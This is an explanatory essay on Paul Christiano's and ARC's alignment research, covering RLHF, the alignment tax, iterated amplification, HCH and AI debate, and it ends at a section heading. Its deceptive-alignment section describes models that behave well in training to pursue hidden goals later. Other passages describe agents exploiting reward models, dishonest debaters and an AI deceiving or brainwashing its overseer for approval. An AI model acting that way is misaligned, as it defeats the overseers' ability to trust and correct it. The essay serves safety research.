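# From iterated amplification to eliciting latent knowledge: the research of Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

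## The problem, the people and the organisations

AI alignment is the problem of building machines that try to do what people want them to do. Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, has worked on it since at least 2016, at the company OpenAI and then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that he founded in 2021. His early methods, amplification and debate, were ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. At ARC he and his colleagues switched to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer, and later to mathematical explanations of neural networks. ARC also housed the evaluations team that became METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Each of these moves rested on a judgement about how hard alignment is, and after ten years there is evidence to check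 those judgements against.

### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. This works well when a programmer can write a formula for the reward, as with the score in a video game, but nobody can write one for a clean table or a helpful answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human judgement in place of a formula.

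Their method runs three processes side by side. An agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm pushes it towards whatever a second neural network, the reward model, scores highly. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare. The reward model meanwhile learns to predict the person's choices. It gives every moment of a clip a reward *r*, adds these up over the clip, and turns the two sums into a probability that the person will prefer clip 1:

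$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum r_1}}{e^{\sum r_1} + e^{\sum r_2}}$$

If *r* adds up to 3 over clip 1 and 2 over clip 2, the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1 is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts *r* to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

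The method needed little human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and they gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which no one had a reward formula. Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep providing comparisons during training, because otherwise the agent could exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers later applied the same method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), a biography on the US standards agency's website, calls it a foundational safety technique.

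The 2017 paper addressed tasks that are hard to demonstrate but easy to recognise, such as a backflip. Its method runs into trouble on tasks where people can do neither. If a model writes two long computer programs and the tidier one has a flaw that no rater can find, raters will consistently prefer the tidier one. The method's allowance for random slips does not help, because this error is not random. The reward model learns the mistaken preference, the agent learns to satisfy it, and more ratings of the same sort only make the reward model better at predicting the mistake. Christiano has used the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that no one can follow. People can approve the design without understanding it and see what happens, or they can refuse and give up everything useful that the AI could do beyond their understanding.

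### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016, before the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) existed, Christiano argued for starting work on this problem early. He thought developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replicate the full range of human behaviour, with larger networks and known training methods, and without any new insight into how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI, and prosaic alignment is the attempt to align such systems. As an example, he described an autonomous company trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. Its shareholders could benefit for as long as they controlled its hardware and its reward. If it became too powerful for them and the police to control, no existing technique would make it act in their interests.

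Christiano gave prosaic AGI a probability of more than 10 per cent and thought this was enough to justify a research programme, partly because the work could start at once. He argued that alignment proposals depended only weakly on the details engineers would fill in on the way to AGI, so researchers would learn little by waiting. He also thought that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times more if powerful AI came within 15 years than if it came later, and that powerful AI was more likely to be prosaic if it came that soon.

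Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older non-profit in the same field, thought that aligning such systems was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper theory of intelligence. Christiano replied that an argument for impossibility has to rule out every possible way of solving the problem, and that no existing argument came close to doing so. He added that if the problem were impossible, this would be well worth establishing, because developers would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. His reply is a good defence of working on the problem, but it gives little reason to expect success, because it only disputes the arguments for impossibility.

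The essay's forecast has proved mostly right. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks, trained on text and then by reinforcement learning. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that he had described them about right but had put too much emphasis on inventing new methods and too little on understanding existing ones scientifically.

### The alignment tax

A company with competitors will not use an alignment method that cripples its system, or at least not for long. This is why researchers are interested in the alignment tax, the extra cost or loss of performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a glossary entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, describes the two extremes. With no tax, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless. Christiano distinguishes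 between persuading companies and governments to accept the tax and reducing it through research. His own work takes the second approach, and he hoped for a method whose additional work would grow more slowly than the work of building the system.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, Christiano's co-author in 2017, separated the lost performance, development costs and delay that can result from aligning a model. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. A model that has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart has a tax of 100 per cent. Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, though his definition gives 30 per cent if the original answer is one of the four. He thought even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

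The alignment taxes that researchers have measured are mostly small. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback, did worse than the original on some tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Raters still preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. At Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that modest interventions did not harm the performance of large models. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) found more mixed results, with losses on reasoning tests that varied from task to task, and pointed out that the field still had no mathematical definition of the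 tax.

These figures measure the alignment tax for methods that depend on people being able to judge the output, so they are little help with the case that worried Christiano. Leike made the same reservation about his own estimates, saying that the techniques stop working once models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. The tax for a method that still works on those tasks is unknown, because nobody has such a method to measure.

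### Deceptive alignment

Besides bad ratings, training can go wrong in a way that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training selects a network for its results, and the network may itself be an optimiser, a system that searches for ways to reach an objective. Its objective may differ from the one the developers trained for. In deceptive alignment, the model understands the developers' objective and pursues it during training, but only because it expects this to serve a different objective later.

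Better raters do not remove this problem. If an honest model and a deceptive one give the same answers to every question in training, they receive the same ratings, so even correct ratings do not favour the honest model. The difference appears only when the deceptive model meets a situation in which good behaviour no longer serves its goals. To find it earlier, someone would have to look inside the network or build a test that the model cannot tell apart from a real opportunity to misbehave. In 2019, how often training produces such models was an open empirical question. The possibility alone mattered to Christiano's programme, because it meant that a complete solution had to do more than improve the ratings.

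### Careers and organisations

Paul Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him. He left at the end of January 2021. In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021), he described ARC as a one-person organisation and saw "a good chance" that theoretical work would bring big improvements within a few years. By early 2022, the research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, according to *ARC is hiring!*.

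ARC's evaluations team developed alongside its theoretical work. The team's leader, Beth Barnes, had earlier worked on ways of supervising advanced models at OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. The team, now called METR, announced its separation from ARC in September 2023 and took its present name that December. In spring 2024, Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Jacob Hilton then ran ARC as executive director, and stayed on as vice-president of research when Christiano returned. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. ARC remains small and lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton.

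| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2021 | Christiano works at OpenAI |
| April 2021 | Christiano announces ARC |
| December 2021 | ARC publishes its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows |
| 2022 | An evaluations team starts work inside ARC |
| December 2023 | The team, by now leaving ARC, takes the name METR |
| April 2024 | Christiano becomes head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
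| Until August 2026 | Jacob Hilton runs ARC |
| 4 August 2026 | Christiano announces his return as executive director |
| September 2026 | Christiano joins the board of the OpenAI Foundation |

The last entry involves a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board and its safety and security committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore helps oversee a developer whose methods he also judges as a researcher. He remains an adviser at CAISI, where he is to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

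### Four judgements about difficulty

People who call alignment "hard" or "easy" often mean different things, and much of the disagreement over Christiano's work comes from confusing those meanings. Four separate beliefs are involved, and each is relevant to a different decision.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that current methods would lead to severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough, but allows that practitioners may adapt in time. In August 2026, Christiano guessed that there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance of these methods failing before AI is broadly superhuman. If the methods keep working, effort is best spent applying them carefully, and ARC's work will have been a precaution that was not needed.

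Even if current methods will fail, a better one may exist, and ARC wants one that works in every plausible case. Christiano concedes in *My research methodology* (2021) that this may be impossible. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he gives one reason for hope, which is that many problems about algorithms turn out to be either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those problems usually have an exact statement, which makes a proof either way possible, while much of the work on alignment consists of looking for an exact statement of the problem.

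A century is far too long, so whether anyone can find the method in time is a separate question from whether it exists. In 2021 Christiano hoped for large gains within a few years. In August 2026 ARC was still trying to develop its central technique, an automatic way to find explanations of what a trained network does. Someone who believes that a solution exists but will come late has reason to work on slowing AI development down, or on making weaker methods last longer.

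Finally, it is unclear whether theory can find the method without experiments on strong models. ARC's researchers try to rule out most proposals on paper, which is quick and needs no large computers. They accept that they may miss methods that exploit some regularity in real networks that nobody would guess from theory alone. If theory is enough, a handful of mathematicians in Berkeley can make progress on their own. Otherwise, the work has to happen mostly inside the companies that build strong models.

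## Iterated amplification: building a trainer out of copies of the model

Human ratings stop working as a training signal when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Christiano's first answer was iterated amplification, which gives the person help from copies of the model being trained. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tried it on small computing problems. They intended it for much larger tasks, such as setting economic policy or protecting a big computer network, which no single person can carry out or judge. Waiting several years to see how an economic policy affected growth would provide some feedback, but a model would learn very slowly from feedback that infrequent.

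### The loop

Suppose someone has to choose the better of two designs for a city's transit system. If she had to decide on the spot, she would probably do it badly. With amplification, she asks one copy of the model to compare the designs' costs, another to compare their usefulness, and a third to look for risks. She then weighs their answers and decides. Each question can be split again. For instance, the question about costs can be split into the costs of construction, maintenance and disruption. The amplified system is the person together with her copies of the model, and its answer should be better than the one the model would give alone.

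In the next step, distillation, X is trained to give in a single step the answer that the amplified system reached more slowly. The improved X replaces the old one as the person's assistant, so she can now handle harder questions, and the loop starts again. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

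At the start, X answers at random, so the person has to work alone and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones, and X learns to copy those answers too. If all goes well, the amplified system always remains slightly more capable than X.

Having a person take part in every training example would cost too much, so the 2018 design has a second model, H′, which learns to imitate her part of the work. Four processes run at once. The person answers a sample of questions with X's help, while the system records which subquestions she asks and how she combines the answers. H′ trains on these records. H′ and copies of X then answer many more questions. X trains on those answers. H′ has to keep learning because X's subanswers change as X improves.

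AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess, learned in a similar way. It searched through possible moves to find better ones than its network would have picked, then trained the network to pick them. The rules of Go determine who has won, but amplification's only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines the answers. That includes value judgements, such as how much risk a city should accept. The method could therefore work where nobody can write down a goal, but nothing outside the loop corrects a mistake the person makes consistently.

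### A worked example

One of the 2018 tasks shows the loop in numbers. A permutation σ is a rule that rearranges a list by sending each item to a different place in it. Take a list of seven numbers, and let σ send 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 7, 7 to 5 and 5 back to 1. The 16th power, σ¹⁶(1), is the number that 1 reaches after 16 applications of σ. Christiano and colleagues used a rule that halves the exponent:

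$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big)$$

A question about the 16th power becomes two questions about the 8th power, where the second starts from the answer to the first. For odd exponents, the rule applies σ one extra time.

| Question | First subquestion | Second subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(1) | σ(1) = 4 | σ(4) = 2 | 2 |
| σ⁴(1) | σ²(1) = 2 | σ²(2) = 3 | 3 |
| σ⁸(1) | σ⁴(1) = 3 | σ⁴(3) = 4 | 4 |
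| σ¹⁶(1) | σ⁸(1) = 4 | σ⁸(4) = 2 | 2 |

The top row doesn't require X, because σ(1) and σ(4) can be looked up. Once X has learned the squares for all seven starting numbers, the amplified system can work out any fourth power with two calls to X. X then learns the fourth powers, any eighth power then takes two calls, and so on.

With distillation, each new level takes two calls. Otherwise, the question about σ¹⁶(1) would require 15 separate splits and 16 look-ups, and the work would double each time the exponent doubled. X also only has to produce the right answers. It doesn't have to halve anything itself, and it may find a quicker method that treats the problem as a whole.

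But errors build up. If X is right about eighth powers 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the amplified system gets both halves of a 16th power right only about 98 per cent of the time. X then imitates that system imperfectly. The researchers found that during training X was always less accurate than the system it imitated, and that system was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down.

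### The ideal limit: HCH

If the loop ran forever and X imitated perfectly, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He defined it in 2016, in an essay republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano proposed HCH as the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

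Some of the problems are in the definition itself. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody does any work, so the questions have to get smaller on the way down. If questions can lead back to themselves, the definition may also have more than one solution. A reader of the essay imagined a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to give the same answer. An HCH in which every Hugh gave this answer would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed, and said that someone would have to rule out bad solutions.

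Nobody can build HCH, so Christiano also described versions that run on real algorithms. In one, a prediction algorithm predicts what the person would say after consulting the same algorithm's predictions. In another, a reinforcement learner looks for the answer that the person would rate most highly after consulting the same learner. Neither version can be more capable than its underlying algorithm. Christiano did not know whether either could be equally capable, but his intuition was that the reinforcement learning version probably could and the prediction version probably could not. The prediction version, which imitates people, would then carry an alignment tax, although it has less incentive to flatter or deceive them.

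### The 2018 experiment

The experiments used a short hand-written program instead of a person to split the questions, and X was a transformer. The five tasks were all puzzles about a set of facts, such as a permutation or a map of connected points. The program could look up single facts and always got the correct value, but it never received the whole set at once.

| Task | What X has to find | Calls to the splitting program |
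|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 steps | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by all the points connected to a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points along one-way links | 24,000 |

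Training began with small puzzles, such as permutations of eight items, and the size increased towards 64 whenever X predicted at least 85 per cent of its training answers correctly. As a baseline, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, needing at worst modestly more training steps than this baseline and about twice the computing per question. They counted this as success because the method is meant for cases with no true answers to train on.

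Amplification also needed far less input from its expert. It called the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of correct examples. Learning to halve an exponent is much easier than learning to compute a 63rd power. The researchers expected the same to hold for realistic tasks, though with much larger numbers, since imitating how a person splits questions might require a strong language model.

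The shortest-path task is the closest of the five to real thinking because its rule for splitting questions is circular. To find the first step from x to y, the program gives X the same question, gets a second suggestion by either repeating the question or picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever suggestion looks closer to y. The suggestions are close to random at first and improve as X learns to compare distances. Circular questions can have bad solutions, as HCH does, but training found a good one here.

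The researchers acknowledge that their experiments were simplified and give no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which they might do it. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could check the results, and they picked the training questions so that every subquestion would be among them. In a real application, the designers would have to anticipate the subquestions themselves. The experiments also could not test whether good intentions survive the loop, which matters for alignment, because a program that halves exponents has no intentions.

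### Can hard thinking be split up?

Amplification is only useful if a person with several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argued that this is a modest requirement. The collaboration can be very inefficient, since even a 10 per cent improvement gives X something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so the task does not have to be divided into parts that can be done simultaneously. The copies also have no careers or office politics to get in the way. Human organisations face all these difficulties and still often outperform individuals.

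But people in an organisation can spend years learning how their part fits the whole. An amplified system has to work with people who each see one small piece for a short time, because training needs many examples of their work and nobody can record thousands of people each spending a year on a problem. In a discussion under *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader asked Christiano what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the level below. That adds up to more than a billion days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that they could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could pass around references to material too long to read, but said most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Christiano's guess therefore depends on a group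 being able to use ideas that none of its members has time to learn.

Ought, a research organisation that studied this question with human volunteers, had discouraging early results. In 2018 it asked programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay, each working for ten minutes before handing over their notes and code. They solved only four of the 40 problems. In one chain of 41 people, a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end because nobody had time to understand the program well enough to find it. Most of the programmers were new to this way of working, so the result is weak evidence of what practised teams could do.

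Ought (2020) published a more careful experiment that tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly judge the whole. An expert read a film review, wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and argued for the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim counted as true only if all its steps passed.

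The researchers analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but missed 14 of the 24 true claims. Overall it was right 69 per cent of the time, while someone who called every claim false would have been right 51 per cent of the time. The 69 per cent figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data. When they used the median judgement and a threshold of 75 per cent, a more ordinary choice, accuracy was 55 per cent. They also could not show that two levels worked better than one, although amplification depends on gains from adding levels.

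The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from remarks scattered across the review but not from any short quotation. In other cases, the opposing expert needed to point out that evidence was missing, but the rules allowed only quotations. Ought expected larger arguments and freer rebuttals to help. They may help with missing evidence, but it is less obvious that they would help when the meaning is spread over a whole text.

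EleutherAI, a group that researches open language models, found similar gains and limits when it gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems. At the simplest level, GPT-3 was right about 66 per cent of the time when it worked in steps and 15 per cent when it had to answer directly. Two levels deeper, the figures were 17 and under 2 per cent. Working in steps helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

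The largest early test on a real task came from OpenAI, where Leike and Christiano managed a project on summarising novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 models that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, so a fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote or compared summaries for single steps, using the model's earlier summaries so that they never had to read the whole book. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read it would have cost more than 50 times as much.

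The model could summarise whole books after training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them. The finished summaries matched human-written ones in quality for about 5 per cent of books. The others often left out important details or missed the wider context. The method carries this risk because a person judging the summary of chapter two cannot know that an event there will become important in chapter thirty. Models can now read much longer texts at once, so this particular use of decomposition is mostly unnecessary.

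Wu and colleagues showed that people can use a model's help to supervise work that would otherwise take too long to check. This is a success for the idea behind amplification, but the project fell short of the full method. It split books into equal pieces, which takes no thought, so it did not test whether people can find good ways to split a problem. The model also went through the whole tree of summaries each time and never learned to produce the final summary in one step. Christiano's judgement that hard thinking can be decomposed was reasonable to test in 2018. These early tests support it for tasks with an obvious structure, but do not settle whether it holds for the difficult tasks that motivated the method. Christiano later worried that a model might have knowledge that no decomposition would reveal.

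### Does imitation keep good intentions intact?

Even if decomposition works, a capable system built from well-meaning parts may not be well-meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote a critique of amplification in March 2018, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagined a huge bureaucracy of people who each work for one day and know no more mathematics than they can learn that day. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that takes substantial calculus to understand. If they managed it by following rules that none of them understood, their good intentions would not help, because none of them could tell whether the technique was being used for good or ill.

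Christiano replied that he had never claimed that good parts always make a good whole. He thought systems go wrong because of specific pressures, such as a powerful search for whatever earns approval. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them into a more capable system that still does none, and repeat. He agreed that a group of aligned people could carry out unaligned optimisation, in which case the method would fail. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle it with simple experiments on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

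Yudkowsky saw exact imitation as the most promising part of the idea. He pointed out that a developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending out mobile phone signals. Training on results therefore rewards a harmful program as much as a harmless one. An exact copy of a decent person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's intentions. But any copy good enough to be useful would be inexact, and Yudkowsky thought the protection could disappear quickly. A copy that people merely cannot tell apart from a person might still do any harm that people cannot detect.

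Yudkowsky also argued that imitating people closely is hard. It is easier, for example, to build a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose play a scholar would mistake for the master's. An AI that could imitate people closely would already be very powerful, so someone would have to make it safe before amplification could begin. One suggestion was to train a million predictors and weed out the dishonest ones by checking them against real people. Yudkowsky estimated that this might take 14 million checks, each requiring a day of human thought, or about 38,000 years in total. He concluded that the method could not produce a safe and powerful AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence.

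Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. He thought clever mathematics could greatly reduce the number of checks, but he had already become pessimistic about training large groups of predictors. For safety he relied on two other methods. One was informed oversight, in which a stronger overseer has enough access to a weaker model's reasoning to notice when an action has a hidden purpose. The other was a way to make a model reliable even in the worst case, for instance by understanding its internals. He wrote that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either proved impossible.

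After this exchange, imitation alone can no longer be relied on to make amplification safe, and its safety depends on two unsolved problems. Christiano pointed out that other approaches to alignment faced the same problems, which is a fair defence of his choice of research but not evidence that amplification would work. He was also encouraged by what he saw as steady progress. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

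### Approval without amplification

Amplification was partly a way to build approval-directed agents, which Christiano had proposed earlier. Such an agent does whatever its overseer would approve of, so it should not lie to her if she would object to being lied to. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the overseer could have powerful computers and many assistants, and one agent could help to oversee a more capable successor. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, argued in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026) that the idea of approval-directed agents is worth keeping even if amplification fails. IDA is the common abbreviation for iterated distillation and amplification.

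Byrnes borrows a distinction from the researcher Abram Demski. An AI that tries to get good evaluations from a person has a reason to deceive or brainwash her, because she will then rate it highly. If the AI instead judges each plan by what she would think of it now, a plan to brainwash her scores badly, since she has not been brainwashed yet. Byrnes finds the same pattern in human pride. Someone who wants the respect of an honest friend they admire could try to trick him into giving it. But when they imagine what the friend would think of the trick, they dislike the idea and usually drop it.

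This leaves two difficulties that Demski identified. A real person could not review the billions or trillions of plans an AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for her, which may make important mistakes. If a plan relies on physics she does not understand, even a perfect substitute could not tell whether she ought to approve. Amplification was supposed to address both difficulties by giving the overseer more help as the AI became more capable. Byrnes has no replacement for it, and says he does not know whether his comparison with pride leads to a safe design. A commenter added that nothing would correct an imagined approver whose opinions drifted away from what is good.

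Byrnes's main objection to amplification is that systems built this way will probably be too weak to matter much, either as a threat or as protection from more powerful AI, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a dangerous imitator. Byrnes compares their importance to that of internet search engines. He argues, in part, that a system cannot learn how to keep learning through imitation alone. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem in mathematics. That is a good reason to be careful about calling current models weak, but not much evidence for amplification, because mathematical answers can often be checked and amplification was designed for questions whose answers can't be.

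## Debate, and the arguments that neither side can check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model argue about a question, and a person decides which of them argued better. The person doesn't have to split a hard question into useful parts, as in amplification, because the models do that work.

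They reasoned that people judge better with a critic's help, because someone who can't see the flaw in an answer may understand it once a critic points it out. The critic may also be wrong, so somebody has to be able to criticise the criticism, and so on until the person judging knows enough to decide.

### The game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to win as often as it can. The debaters may give the same answer, so the rules never force either of them to defend a lie. After training, people can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

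In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They leave out most other considerations, such as the beaches and the weather in February, and follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because switching concedes that Bali is a better answer than Alaska.

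If both debaters are strong, the single line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they did not take, since either debater would have taken a better one. Similarly, an amateur can judge a game between two Go masters by checking the rules and counting the score, without understanding the moves. This depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They said only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

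### Why a weak judge might be enough

Their theoretical support for the claim comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program H that can only make short checks. On its own, H can settle only easy questions. If Alice may give H a solution to check, H can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. If Bob may answer her, and she may answer him, the range grows with every round. Alice wins on question *q* if

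$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

With perfect play, Alice wins if she has an opening statement that lets her answer whatever Bob says, at every turn, until the human judge agrees with her. If debates can lengthen in proportion to the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time.

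Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge can catch the error by checking Alice's additions and testing whether that number is prime.

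However, Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the right count for each half. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he knows these counts. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Amplification can in theory solve the same class of problems as debate. Debate has the advantage that nobody needs to think up good subquestions, because each debater has a strong incentive to find the weak point in the other's answer. But people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a model trained to convince them may learn to mislead them. Two honest debaters might also lose the ability to expose lies, which would let one of them start lying again. Rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would be worse, since they could agree on the same lie.

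### Debating about handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, chosen at random. Both debaters saw the whole image. The honest one claimed the correct digit and the liar claimed another. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits looked more likely.

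| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins when the liar commits to a digit | Honest wins when the liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The honest debater usually won, even though the liar could choose the best of nine false digits for each image. Requiring the liar to commit to a digit made a large difference because the honest debater could then pick pixels that ruled out that particular lie. Many successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The researchers thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so nobody could point to an empty space where an 8 would have a stroke. Ought later met a similar problem when it allowed its experts to argue only with quotations.

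The debaters in this experiment chose their moves by search rather than by learning to debate. The search had full access to the judge and approximated perfect play. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested whether a judge can cope with selective evidence, but not with false reasoning, which is the greater worry with language.

### People debating physics

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in *Writeup* (2020). Two people who understood a physics problem stood in for highly capable models, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. The judge knew less physics. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts.

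The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set this high target because a small average benefit would not show that honesty has a systematic advantage, and without that advantage, training could still teach a model to lie. The early free-text debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them and steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

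The researchers responded with new rules, and each rule tended to expose another way to cheat.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule that the researchers added |
|---|---|
| Avoided giving a precise answer | Debaters list their claims, and the next round deals with one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that gave a misleading impression | The debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
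| Changed the meaning of a word during the debate | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returned to the same question again and again | Choosing the next claim to dispute costs part of the score |
| Claimed to be more certain than the evidence allowed | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

Cross-examination was the most important of these. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, "the iceberg" would sink lower and displace more water, so the tub would overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this does not make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced does not increase. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on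 which part of the argument was challenged.

If the debaters are models, the honest one could ask a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the original statement, what "the iceberg" meant. The copy does not know where the attack will come, so it must either choose one meaning, which exposes the false step, or give inconsistent answers that the honest debater can show to the judge. Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters went back and replayed a round when an answer surprised their opponent. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. This result also assumes unlimited computing power.

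### A thousand steps and one mistake

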